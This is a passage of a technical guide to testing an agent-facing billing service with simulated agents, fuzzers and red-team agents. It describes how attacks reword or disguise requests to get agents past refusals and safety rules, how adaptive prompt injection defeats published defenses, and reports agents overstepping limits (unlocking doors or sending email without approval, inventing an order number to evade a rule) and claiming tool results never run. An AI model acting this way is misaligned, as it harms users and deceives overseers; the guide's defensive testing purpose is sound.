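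The same mistake is possible with the billing service. Suppose an agent pays a refund twice in a tenth of the runs where the reply is lost. It may have never called `list_charges`, called it before the refund was visible, or seen the refund and paid again anyway. Making reads up to date would fix the second problem but not the first. For each run, the harness should therefore record when the refund took effect, when a reply first showed it to the agent, and when the agent sent the refund again, so that the developer can count the three cases separately.

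## Running the service against simulated agents

A scripted caller can show that the billing service handles a repeated refund correctly, but not whether an agent would understand the `refund` tool. To find that out, the developer has to let real models use a test copy of the service. A *caller panel* is a fixed set of agents that attempt a fixed set of tasks, so that the developer can rerun them after a change and compare the results.

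Running a service against simulated agents is most clearly needed when every other test passes. *My MCP Server Code Works, but the Agent Fails*, by Murray and Chun, presents mcpchecker, an open-source program from the software company Red Hat that runs agents against MCP servers. The demonstration server had four text tools with names such as `process` and `transform` and no useful descriptions. The agent got seven of nine tasks right, but only by editing the text itself instead of calling the server, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Your MCP Server Works. Your Agent Doesn't. Here's Why*. Once the tools had clear names and descriptions, the agent used them and passed all nine tasks. If the original tools had contained safety checks, the agent would have bypassed them all.

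### Building the panel

Each combination of the following choices is one *cell* of the panel:

- **Model.** The panel should include models from several companies, and at least one small or old model, because some shops will use those.
- **Scaffold.** The same model can make different calls in a different scaffold. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, found that agents reported tool results without having run any tool in up to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. The main cause was the scaffold. If a model wrote a tool call and a final answer together, the scaffold accepted the answer and never made the call.
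- **System prompt.** One version can be minimal and another can resemble what a shop would write, such as an instruction to settle complaints quickly.
- **Task.** Some tasks should be impossible under the service's rules, to see what agents do when the service refuses.
- **Simulated user.** A second model plays the customer or shop employee and answers the agent's questions. Tasks that need no conversation can do without one.

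Four models, two scaffolds, two prompts and 20 tasks make 320 combinations, or 2,560 runs if the developer repeats each combination eight times. The developer could reduce the number of runs by trying the second scaffold and prompt on only a few tasks.

Each run then takes four steps:

1. Load the same starting records into a fresh copy of the service, with an empty ledger.
2. Put a recording proxy between the agent and the service. The proxy logs every call and reply, and neither side needs any changes.
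3. Start the agent with an empty context, give it the task, and let it work until it stops or reaches a limit on calls.
4. Save the log, the ledger and the final state, and score them.

Skipping the first step makes results hard to interpret. When Gurram replayed 10,396 recorded calls to stateless simulated tools, every result matched the original. The simulated calendar couldn't be checked this way because concurrent runs had shared its records.

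### Scoring the final state

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of τ²-bench, also grades agents by the final state of the database. Scoring the agent's written answer is easier but much less reliable. Gurram scored the same 306 runs of Gemini-2.0-Flash two ways. A text comparison with stored reference answers passed 63.4% of them, while a check of the calls, their arguments, the resulting state and the values in the answer passed 5.6%. The gap is so large partly because the reference answers described the task ("Event deleted") and contained no correct values to compare.

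The expected state can be wrong too. In 360 of the 945 tasks that Gurram could verify, the stored list of correct calls contradicted the request the agent received. The developer should therefore do each task by hand once before blaming an agent for failing it.

An agent can also reach the correct final state through dangerous steps. Red Hat runs mcpchecker on its server for Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many machines. When Kubernetes rejected an update, agents tended to delete the resource and create it again with the change. The final configuration was right, but deleting a live resource can cause an outage and lose data. Mcpchecker detected this because it also checks which tools the agent called. Red Hat then changed the server to resolve such conflicts itself.

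Something similar could happen in the billing service. Suppose a shop charged €50 for order 1234 when the price was €40, and an employee asks an agent to correct it. The agent should refund €10, but might do this:

```
start: order 1234 has charge A, €50, no refunds
1. refund A €50                      -> accepted
2. create_charge order 1234, €40     -> refused: order already charged
3. create_charge order 1234-b, €40   -> accepted
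```

The customer has paid €40, so a test that checks only the net payment would pass. But the agent made up an order number to get around the rule that each order has one charge. None of the five billing properties forbids this, because nobody had thought to require that the order exist.

A task's scoring rules should therefore list forbidden actions as well as required results. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) produces both from a recording of a successful run. A model reads the recording and writes a new task that lists the effects an agent must achieve and the "minefields", or actions it must not take.

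The developer should keep the task score separate from the property checks. An agent may fail to issue a refund because it is weak, but if any agent gets the service to refund more than the charge, the service is at fault.

### Why a panel is not a sample

The average failure rate across simulated agents depends on the mix of models on the panel, which the developer chose, so it can differ from the rate in real traffic. Suppose the panel has two equally weighted models, and 5% of all tasks end in a duplicate refund. If all the duplicates came from one model, that model's rate is 10%, and if it sends only 5% of real traffic, the real rate is 0.5%. Models can differ widely, as they did with delayed writes in LIMBO.

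A panel of simulated agents works better as a set of probes, each chosen because it behaves differently from the others, than as a sample of callers. Pollsters can generalise because they draw people at random from a population, but a developer picks models from a list that doesn't include future callers. One agent may retry quickly, another may give up early, and a small model may invent arguments. A fifth model that behaves like the first four adds cost but finds few new faults. After a few rounds, the developer can check which faults only one member found and keep the members that found them.

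The faults themselves don't depend on the mix: if one agent can get the service to accept order 1234-b, so can any other caller.

### Succeeding every time

Repeating a cell shows how consistent an agent is. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure for this called pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all of k runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If task i succeeds with probability pᵢ, and there are N tasks, then

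pass^k = (1/N) Σ pᵢᵏ

This metric differs from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several times and keep the best result, but a shop whose agent handles refunds for eight customers needs all eight to go right.

For a given average success rate, pass^k is lowest when all tasks are equally unreliable and rises as failures become more concentrated in a few tasks. If every task has a success rate of 0.9, pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 0.43. If half the tasks always succeed and the other half succeed 80% of the time, the average is still 0.9, but pass^8 is (1 + 0.8⁸)/2, or 0.58. In 2024 results on the retail tasks of τ-bench, an agent succeeded about 61% of the time and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been 2%.

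The true success rates are unknown, so the developer has to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If a task succeeded in c of n runs, the estimate is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. It is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With nine successes in ten runs, there are 45 groups of eight and nine of them contain no failure, so the estimate is 0.20. That looks harsh next to 0.9⁸, but the simpler calculation is too generous on average. For a task with a true rate of 0.9 and ten runs, the simple calculation averages 0.55, while the formula averages the correct 0.43.

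An average score can stay steady even when results on individual tasks vary from run to run. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran a mid-range model five times on the same 32 combinations of scenario and simulated user. The overall score hardly changed, with a mean of 67.3 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.9. Yet only 15 combinations passed every time, while one always failed and the other 16 gave mixed results. A developer should check those 16 for ambiguous descriptions or confusing errors. A single run would have recorded each of them as a pass or a failure and missed the variation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes published results for too often relying on a single run.

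### How the interface changes the caller

A panel also lets the developer compare two versions of an interface, because both face the same callers. In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) gave an agent the same information about its tools in three forms: prose, a formal schema, and a schema with detailed error messages for invalid calls. The agent had three to 12 steps to diagnose faults in a simulated software system.

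| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema with detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid calls | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that did not help | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Tasks solved | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The schema reduced invalid calls by almost a third, but useless valid calls rose by even more. Part of that rise follows from the definitions, since only a valid call can count as useless. Detailed errors made no difference. The study is a pilot with eight tasks, three random seeds and 276 scored runs. Its only model, a small version of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, solved none of the tasks, so the study can't show whether a schema helps an agent succeed. The result is still a reason not to judge an interface by its count of rejected calls, which can fall while the agent gets no closer to finishing.

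Red Hat tested a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a widely used server. Murray and Chun replaced the Kubernetes server's tools with a single tool that ran scripts written by the agent, an approach called "code mode". The pass rate fell from 87.5% to 41.6%. The model may have had too few familiar patterns to follow, because the scripts had to use functions based on the server's own tools rather than Kubernetes's official programming library, which has many examples online. When the agent also got a tool for searching the available functions, it passed 91.7% of tasks but used four times as many tokens. When it had both code mode and the ordinary tools, it chose code mode about 6% of the time.

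These rates are consistent with 21, 10 and 22 passes out of 24. If so, the best two versions differ by only one task. The fall to 41.6% is too large to dismiss as easily. A conventional test would have missed it, because the scripts could do everything the tools could.

Better descriptions can also cause problems if they are longer. Murray and Chun found that agents gave up sooner as tool definitions and results took up more of the context, often telling the user how to finish the job instead of finishing it. A billing developer who expands a description to prevent one mistake should therefore rerun the whole panel, including the tasks that already passed.

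### How faithful simulated users are

When a model plays the customer, its behavior affects which calls the service receives. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept the agent (GPT-5.5) and its 375 tasks fixed and changed only the model that played the user. The average task score moved by 15.2 points. In 24.4% of the successful runs, the simulated user had broken its instructions, most often by giving information before the agent asked for it. This hardly affected the score, but in successful runs it reduced the agent's tool calls by an average of 1.06. A developer's test traffic would therefore contain too few lookups even if the success rate were accurate.

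*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of simulated users with real people. In it, 451 people played the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, and 31 simulators did the same tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. People wrote very short messages in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and were polite in 15% of their messages, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. On an index that combines behavior, outcomes and ratings, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Telling one simulator how people differ from simulators and asking it to act accordingly lowered its score from 70.9 to 64.6.

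Simulated users can make tasks harder or easier than real users do. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, studied 18 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with real American users. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with real ones. Some of this difference is to be expected, because the researchers sorted the tasks using just five simulated runs each, few enough for luck to affect the results. But the gap between simulated and real success rates also varied by dialect, averaging 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

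Other checks of simulated users have been more favorable. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), reviewers found only four wrong replies among 312 from a simulated user, and changing the user model had little effect on scores. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), four of 194 conversations contained a mistake by the simulated user that could have prevented success. These studies counted errors, though, and a simulated customer who opens with the order number, date and amount has made no error, even though a real customer might leave the agent to search and guess.

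The simulator that sounds most human is not necessarily the best one for testing. In a study of search systems, *SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) found almost no correlation (0.09) between how human a classifier judged a simulator to be and how well the simulator ranked the systems. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026), which used 483 conversations with people, also found that realistic style and realistic failures are separate qualities. Existing quality checks also miss some bad simulators. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users, such as approving broken work. The best of four existing sets of checks detected six. The researchers' own set detected all ten, but they had also chosen the faults.

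As a simple precaution, the billing service's developer can write each task in two versions, one where the user gives every detail at the start and one where the user says only "I was charged too much" and then answers the agent's questions. If the second version produces new kinds of calls, testing with only a cooperative simulated user would not have produced them. A few sessions with real people can then show what both versions missed.

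### Many agents, one resource

A service that works for each agent separately can still fail them as a group. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built 77 scenarios in which users compete for a limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. They compared one agent serving everybody (a coordinator) with teams in which each user had their own agent.

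In one environment, between four and 16 researchers shared a token budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 7% of the best possible value when they couldn't message each other and 30% when they could, compared with 64% for a coordinator. In the larger teams, many agents never acted. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. The tool let every agent do this, but a service with an ownership rule like the billing service's would have rejected those calls.

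In another environment, a change to the service reduced such problems. Groups ordered food or booked a trip together, and one agent often checked out before reading a message with another user's request. Paliskara and colleagues changed the MCP server to block checkout while the agent had unread messages, then reran the failed runs. With the block, agents honored the request in 73.1% of the Opus 5 reruns and 62.3% of the Sonnet 5 reruns. Without any change, they did so in 45.5% and 30.3%, so the block accounts for roughly 30 percentage points. Any developer who tests a fix only on failed runs also needs to rerun them without the fix.

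Agents that run the same model also tend to react the same way to new information. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gave identical agents a choice between two services, one of which had just recovered from an outage. When the agents learned that the recovered service had completed a job, they could all switch to it at once and leave the other idle. An error message that gives every caller the same retry time could cause a similar rush.

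The daily refund cap is the billing service's shared resource. To test it, the developer could start ten agents for one shop at the same moment, each with a €150 refund to make. The €1,000 cap allows six of these refunds. The ledger will show whether the cap held, and the log will show whether the other four agents reported the refusal, kept retrying, or refunded the remaining €100 and told the customer that the refund was complete.

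### Replaying a failure without the model

Once the panel has found a failure, the developer can reproduce it without a model. For the invented order number, the harness loads the saved starting state and sends the three recorded calls in order, replacing charge A's old identifier with its new one. The test passes only if the service refuses the third call, so it fails until the developer makes the service check order numbers against the shop's real orders. After that, the test will catch the fault if it returns. It costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same result with the same seed and clock. If the original run included an injected fault, such as a lost reply, the recording must include that too.

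The test should check the property and ignore the exact wording of the old replies, or it will fail whenever somebody improves an error message. The developer can also shorten the recording, as with any failing sequence. Here, the first call can be removed because the service would accept order 1234-b even without the refund.

Some replay tools instead keep the tools' replies and change the model. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a "mock" mode that feeds stored results to a new model and compares its conclusions with the old model's. This fails when the new model makes its calls in a different order, because calls then get replies meant for other calls. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) avoids this by matching stored replies to a call's arguments and the state of the session. The billing developer seldom needs stored replies from the billing service, because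 the real service is available. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a more useful method, running new code at chosen points and taking everything else from the recording. The developer could run new refund code while taking the card processor's replies from the recording.

A replay can't show how an agent would respond to the corrected service. After the third call fails, an agent might give up, ask the employee, or try order 1234-c. Only another run with a model can answer that, so what the developer has to repeat depends on what changed:

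| What changed | Replay saved calls | Rerun the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Service code, with the same interface and replies | Yes | No |
| Tool names, descriptions, schemas or error messages | Yes | Yes, every model |
| A new model or scaffold that callers are likely to use | No | Yes, the cells it affects |
| A new property | Yes, with the new check | Only if the saved runs never exercise it |

After a new model release, the replays are still valid but the panel's success rates are out of date. The developer can start with the tasks that move money and those that gave mixed results before, running the old and new models against the same version of the service so that any difference comes from the model. Callers can also change without a new model, as Claude Code did in spring 2026, so a small part of the panel should run on a schedule, perhaps weekly, even when nothing seems to have changed.

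## Fuzzing the service through an agent

A panel of simulated agents attempts tasks that the developer wrote, so it finds only the problems those tasks reach. A fuzzer can search more widely if it generates prompts for an agent instead of calls to the service. The agent turns each prompt into calls, and the harness checks their effects.

Fuzzing a service through a model is much slower than fuzzing it directly. Direct fuzzers can make hundreds of thousands of calls an hour, while ChainFuzzer, a tool described below, makes about 3,500. The model also corrects strange arguments and refuses some requests, which hides flaws in the code. Direct fuzzing is therefore still better for finding those flaws, but it leaves other questions unanswered.

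| Question | Direct fuzzing | Fuzzing through an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code mishandle this request? | Yes, it can tell | Only if the agent sends the request |
| Could someone get an agent to send it? | No | Yes, for the agents tested |
| Does a tool's description lead agents to make the wrong call? | No | Yes |
| Do agents follow a rule that only the description states? | No | Yes |

The slower method is worth using once direct tests have found a dangerous request, or when the service depends on agents understanding its descriptions.

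### Harmless prompts and misleading descriptions

*ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first automated method for testing tool descriptions with an agent. The team had run American Fuzzy Lop, a well-known fuzzer, directly on an agent tool for several hours, and it never produced an input that resembled an agent's real use of the tool.

ToolFuzz looks for crashes in four steps:

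1. It fuzzes the tool directly until some arguments cause an error. For example, a map search tool failed on queries of 100 characters or more, a limit its description didn't mention.
2. It shows a model the description and asks it to call the tool with those arguments. If the model declines, ToolFuzz assumes the arguments fall outside the tool's documented use and drops them.
3. A model writes an ordinary request that should lead to those arguments, such as finding places at a very long address.
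4. The agent gets the request, and ToolFuzz keeps it only if the tool fails again.

Wrong answers are harder to detect because nothing crashes. ToolFuzz generates several versions of a request that should all have the same result, such as requests to find a "grocery store near San Jose" and a "supermarket near SJ USA". Here, the agent turned four versions into four different searches, and only one returned any shops (ten). ToolFuzz reports a problem only if the arguments differ, the tool's replies differ, and the agent's answer does not match the answer a model predicted.

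Milev and colleagues used ToolFuzz to test 32 public tools from LangChain, a popular library for building agents, and 35 tools they had written themselves. For comparison, they asked GPT-4o for prompts that would make each tool fail, once with the tool's source code and once without. ToolFuzz found 622 prompts that led to wrong answers, while the two simpler methods found 15 and 11. The paper summarizes this as 20 times more, but many of the 622 prompts may expose the same gap in a tool's description. Another 534 of ToolFuzz's reports (46%) were false alarms, compared with over 90% for the simpler methods.

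When testing for crashes, ToolFuzz found 41 distinct errors, about as many as the two simpler methods (42 and 38), but it needed only a sixth as many prompts as one and a ninth as many as the other.

One wrong answer came from a tool that searches PubMed, a database of medical papers. When a user asked for papers from 2020, the agent put "2020" among the search words and got a paper from 2024. PubMed has a special format for dates, but the tool's description left it out. Once the researchers added it, the agent searched correctly.

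The failed prompts can also help a model rewrite tool descriptions. On a set of file tasks, GPT-4o-mini's success rate with a terminal tool rose from 21.5% to 30.4% after such a rewrite, compared with 25.4% after a rewrite that didn't use the failed prompts. With file tools that already had good descriptions, using the failed prompts added only about 1.5 percentage points.

The billing developer can use the same method to find out whether agents send cents to `create_charge`, which expects euros. The fuzzer would ask the agent for a charge of "€20", "20 euros" and "twenty euros", each on its own identical copy of the service. If the agent sends 2000 every time, a consistency check will miss the mistake because the calls match. The developer can find it by checking the ledger, since each copy should contain one charge of €20. Checking against a known amount also avoids false alarms from a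 model guessing the expected result.

### Rules that exist only in words

Descriptions often also contain safety rules, such as "ask before deleting". In *No Attack Required*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested such rules in *agent skills*, packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teach an agent to use a product. They started with 13,433 skills from the marketplace of OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, and kept 402 that stated safety rules, could change something and handled sensitive data.

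The fuzzer SEFZ turns each rule into a forbidden path through the agent's actions. For "ask before deleting", the path leads from a user's request to a deletion with no confirmation in between. A model labels the recorded steps, and ordinary code then checks for the path. A run scores one third if it contains the start of the path, two thirds if it also contains the end, and 1 if it breaks the rule.

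SEFZ uses these scores to choose how to reword the next request. It might make the user's consent vague, claim that somebody else has approved, replace "delete" with "clean up", or set an amount just below a limit. It does not use planted instructions or other attempts to override the agent's orders.

Agents broke at least one rule in 120 of the 402 skills (29.9%), and testing took an average of 11 minutes per skill. In 26 skills, Li and colleagues found previously unknown flaws that they considered security-relevant. By the time of the paper, maintainers or the platform had confirmed three of these. The researchers chose skills that had rules to break, so the 29.9% doesn't apply to skills in general. It also describes worst-case behavior, because SEFZ ran each request three times and combined the records.

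One of the skills controlled door locks, and its instructions required the agent to always ask before unlocking. When a user asked the agent to unlock the front door, it did so immediately, using a general-purpose command in the skill that bypassed the confirmation script. The script itself defaulted to yes if nobody could type an answer.

In another case, an agent drafted an email and asked for approval. The simulated user replied, "I'm not going to generate that content", which sounds more like a model declining its role than a customer answering. The reply clearly wasn't approval, but the agent sent the email anyway, reasoning that the user had already agreed by supplying the subject and text.

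Reading the rules carefully would not have been enough to catch these problems. In 46 of the 120 skills, a separate model had rated every rule as clear and specific. Li and colleagues trace most of the failures to six weaknesses:

- The rule assumes that a person is at the keyboard.
- It covers some operations but not others that are just as dangerous.
- It leaves words such as "confirm" or "sensitive" undefined.
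- It depends on a script or list that doesn't exist.
- It appears after the instructions it is meant to limit.
- It conflicts with another rule.

A billing developer might write in the description of `refund` that agents must ask the shop's owner before refunding more than €100. Fuzzing through an agent can show how often agents ignore this, but the service can't verify whether the agent asked. If the rule matters, the service should hold large refunds until the owner approves them through a separate channel.

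### Hostile prompts aimed at one tool

An attacker would word requests to reach a particular flaw. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such requests for MCP servers. It covers three types of flaw, in which a tool's argument can run system commands, reach files outside the permitted folder, or make the server contact addresses it shouldn't.

1. VIPER-MCP first uses static analysis, which examines code without running it. It looks for a path from a tool's argument to a risky operation, such as starting a program.
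2. A second analysis identifies the tool that contains this path, because the agent has to choose that tool to reach the flaw.
3. A model writes four requests in different styles, and an agent tries each one on a test copy of the server. Monitoring code records whether the argument reaches the risky operation.
4. Another model scores each attempt on two questions: did the agent choose the right tool, and how far did the argument get? If the agent chose the wrong tool, VIPER-MCP rewords the request. If the tool was right but the argument fell short, it changes the argument.
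5. The best attempt becomes a starting point for the next round.

Scoring the argument separately from the tool call is useful because agents often change the values they pass on. In one test, the agent kept replacing a suspicious value with a normal project number. In another, it "cleaned up" unusual characters, and the search took eight rounds. Checking only whether the agent called the tool would have missed these changes.

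Sun and colleagues ran VIPER-MCP on 39,884 open-source repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities, each with an observable effect. So far, 67 have CVE numbers, which identify flaws in a public catalogue. The researchers also compared VIPER-MCP with two existing scanners on 130 servers with known vulnerabilities and 130 that two experts had judged free of them.

| Tool | False alarms on sound servers | Vulnerable servers missed |
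|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 0% | 7.7% |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 24.6% | 73.1% |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 43.1% | 63.8% |

The comparison favors VIPER-MCP, because it had originally discovered 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. If it found all of those again, its ten misses were among the other 63, a miss rate of 16%, which is still far lower than the other scanners' overall rates. Cisco's scanner judged tools by their descriptions, and MCPSafetyScanner tried the tools without using their code as a guide.

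The scores mattered too. When VIPER-MCP picked the starting point for each round at random, it triggered flaws on 77 servers instead of 120.

### Flaws that need several tools

Some flaws appear only when one tool's output reaches another. Suppose `create_charge` accepts any text as an order number, and `send_receipt` copies that text into an email without checking it. An attacker could put a misleading link in an email that the customer trusts. A tester who tried each tool alone could easily miss this, because neither storing odd text nor sending a receipt looks like a flaw by itself.

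*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) looked for such flaws in 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools. It starts from tools that can do something dangerous and works backwards. It links two tools if one's output fits the other's input, or if one can save data that the other later reads. A model then discards chains that no realistic task would use.

The next difficulty is getting an agent to follow the chain. ChainFuzzer writes a prompt, compares the agent's calls with the planned ones, and repairs the prompt if they differ. It accepts a prompt once the agent has followed the chain five times in a row. In a sample of 200 chains, agents followed the plan in 27% of runs with the original prompts and 95% with the repaired ones. Finally, ChainFuzzer inserts a harmful value at the start of the chain, through either the user's request or outside content such as a web page,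 and checks whether that value reaches the dangerous operation.

ChainFuzzer found 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of them (83%) needed more than one tool. It found only 63 without the chains and 96 without the prompt repairs. In 140 cases the harmful value came from outside content, so the user could have been honest.

ChainFuzzer (Wu and colleagues) defines a flaw more broadly than VIPER-MCP (Sun and colleagues). In ChainFuzzer's opening example, an agent searches for a software fix, downloads a file and runs it with a tool meant for running code. VIPER-MCP excludes tools designed to run commands because they are working as intended. ChainFuzzer also counts a command flaw as confirmed when the harmful value reaches the function that runs commands, even if nothing visible happens afterwards. ChainFuzzer's count of 365 flaws is therefore not comparable with VIPER-MCP's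 106.

### From candidate to confirmed flaw

Studies that report thousands of flaws may have tested very few of them. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the results of its scanner, SCAN-MCP, into three levels of evidence: candidates, reported findings and confirmed findings. Work such as VIPER-MCP suggests dividing confirmed findings into two levels.

| Level | What the tester has | What is still unknown |
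|---|---|---|
| Candidate | A plausible path through the code | Whether any call triggers the flaw |
| Reported | A model's plan for the calls and their expected effect | Whether the plan works |
| Confirmed by direct calls | The expected effect, after a person made the calls | Whether an agent would make them |
| Confirmed through an agent | The same effect, after an agent made the calls | How often other agents would |

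SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports from 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. Analysts tested all 150 reports from a random sample of 100 servers by calling the tools directly in an isolated environment, and confirmed 124 (83%). Some of the other 26 went unconfirmed only because the analysts lacked a login or an outside service, so those flaws may be real.

The 83% may not hold for all 27,123 reports, because servers with at least 50 tools accounted for 31% of all reports about chains of tools but none of those in the sample.

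The evidence on chains is stronger for the cases the analysts tested. They confirmed 19 of 20 chain reports, then ran the last tool in each of the 19 chains alone from the same starting state. None of these runs produced the harmful effect. One server had a tool that blocked dangerous commands and another that wrote files. A caller could save a blocked command in a file and then run the file, because the blocking tool checked only the text of the call.

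Without its filters for weak reports, SCAN-MCP produced 519 reports on the same 100 servers, and analysts confirmed 168. The filters therefore removed 325 reports that the analysts couldn't confirm, but also 44 real flaws. Strict filters make sense for researchers who scan 10,000 servers, but the developer of one billing service can check more reports per server and should probably use looser ones.

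*MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) sets a useful standard of proof for tests that involve an agent. It counts an attack as successful only if the records or final state show the harm and the recorded calls link the harm to the attacker's input. The agent's own account doesn't count as evidence. By this standard, attacks succeeded in 31.9% of 2,579 runs with four models.

Hao and Tan also compared what a tester can learn with and without running the agent. Checks of tool descriptions, argument formats and other published details could find four of their six types of developer mistake, with an F1 score of 0.73. (F1 combines false alarms and misses into one number, with 1 being perfect.) The other two types involve data moving from one tool to another, or from an image into a tool call, and finding them required a record of an actual run.

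### When the agent refuses

Suppose direct fuzzing shows that `refund` sometimes pays out on another shop's charge, but every agent the developer tries refuses to make that call. The developer then has to decide whether the flaw is safe to leave unfixed.

It can be reasonable to leave the flaw unfixed, at least for a while, because developers have limited time and the agent's refusals stop many attacks. Wu and colleagues took 100 flaws that ChainFuzzer had already confirmed and tried the most obvious version of each attack five times. Only 18.2% of the attempts worked. The risk is even lower if a company runs the only agent that can reach the service, since outsiders can't call the tool directly.

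But a refusal may depend on how the attack looks. When ChainFuzzer disguised the harmful values, the success rate on the same 100 flaws rose to 88.6%. Neither rate applies to flaws in general, because ChainFuzzer had already triggered every flaw in the sample. Still, a developer who tried only undisguised values would have considered many of these flaws unreachable.

The model that writes the hostile prompts may also refuse. Sun and colleagues tried five models in that role and the same five as the agent that received the prompts. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote the prompts, VIPER-MCP triggered flaws on 83 to 88 of the 130 vulnerable servers, depending on the agent, and on 83 when the agent was Claude Haiku 4.5. When Haiku wrote the prompts, VIPER-MCP triggered flaws on two servers at most, largely because Haiku refused to write attacks. A developer who used Haiku for both jobs would have found almost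 no flaws and might have attributed this to the agent's caution. The harness should therefore record separately whether the prompt writer refused, the agent refused, or the service rejected the call.

An agent's refusal protects the service only from that agent. SCAN-MCP's analysts triggered flaws without using a model, and anyone with valid credentials for the billing service could do the same. Wu and colleagues warn against relying on the model as the main defense and recommend putting checks in the tools. Trusting the agent to restrain itself is one of the six developer mistakes Hao and Tan list.

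The case for fixing the flaw is stronger, because the service still pays out on another shop's charge whenever the call arrives. The refusals can justify fixing a more urgent flaw first. The developer should save the call as a test that sends it directly to the service, without relying on a model that might refuse.

Refusals matter more when a harmful call, such as a €40 refund of the wrong order, breaks none of the service's properties. If an attacker asks for such a call, the agent's refusal may be the only thing that prevents it.

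## Using red-team agents to steer the caller

An agent that refuses a harmful request may accept a reworded version. To find out how long its refusals last, testers use a *red-team agent*, a model that plays the attacker. It writes text for the agent being tested (the *target*) to read, then rewrites it until the target makes the harmful call. This shows how easily an attacker can steer a caller. The billing developer also needs a different kind of test to find out how much harm a steered caller could do.

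### What the attacker can do

The results depend on the *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker controls, what it observes and how many attempts it gets.

Suppose the attacker is a customer of a shop that uses the billing service. The customer can email the shop and choose the name on an order, and the shop's agent may read both. The customer can't change the shop's instructions to its agent or the service's tool descriptions. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) sets similar limits for OpenAI's red-team agent. The agent may alter one tool reply or a few unimportant files, and automatic checks reject attacks that go further.

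Attackers also differ in what they can observe. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access to the target model: its internal workings, its output with probabilities, or its output alone. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) separately considers what the attacker knows about the user's task. An attacker may know exactly what the user asked for, or may need one text that works for many tasks.

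The number of attempts is easy to underestimate because the shop may see only one hostile email after the attacker has tried hundreds of versions on a private copy of the same model.

### The attack loop

Most red-team agents repeat the same four steps:

1. Propose a text that should lead the target to the attacker's goal.
2. Run the target on its ordinary task, with the text in place, against a fresh copy of the service.
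3. Read the outcome. Ordinary code checks the state or the ledger for the harmful effect, and the red-team agent usually gets a record of the run too.
4. Revise the text, or abandon it and try a different approach.

The loop stops when an attack succeeds or the attempts run out. Some red-team agents, like VIPER-MCP, also get a score for partial progress. Hofer and colleagues had a model score this progress from 1 to 10, but checked the final state to decide whether an attack had succeeded.

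The tester doesn't need access to the target's internals. Hofer and colleagues found that, on a small open model, an attacker using only the target's replies succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 24.1% for one using the model's internal gradients. Wallace and colleagues found that, with the same number of queries, an attacker that saw each result before writing its next attack succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts.

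### Why fixed attack sets mislead

Replaying a fixed collection of known attacks is cheaper and gives every model the same test, but it can make a weak defense look strong. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defenses against prompt injection and *jailbreaks*, in which users try to get forbidden content from a model. Most of the defenses were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defense, they got past most of the defenses more than 90% of the time.

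For example, a defense called Spotlighting marks text so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted content. As few as 1% of the standard attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated email, banking, travel and chat tasks, succeeded against it, compared with over 95% of adaptive attacks. Adaptive attacks got past a filter called PIGuard less often, but still 71% of the time. Another defense, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless task and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. The attacker succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about this check and 95% of the time when it knew how it worked.

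The researchers tested different defenses on different benchmarks, so these rates can't be used to rank the defenses. Automated search was also less effective than human attackers. On a subset of the scenarios, it succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a human competition collectively succeeded in all of them.

### Attacks on more recent models

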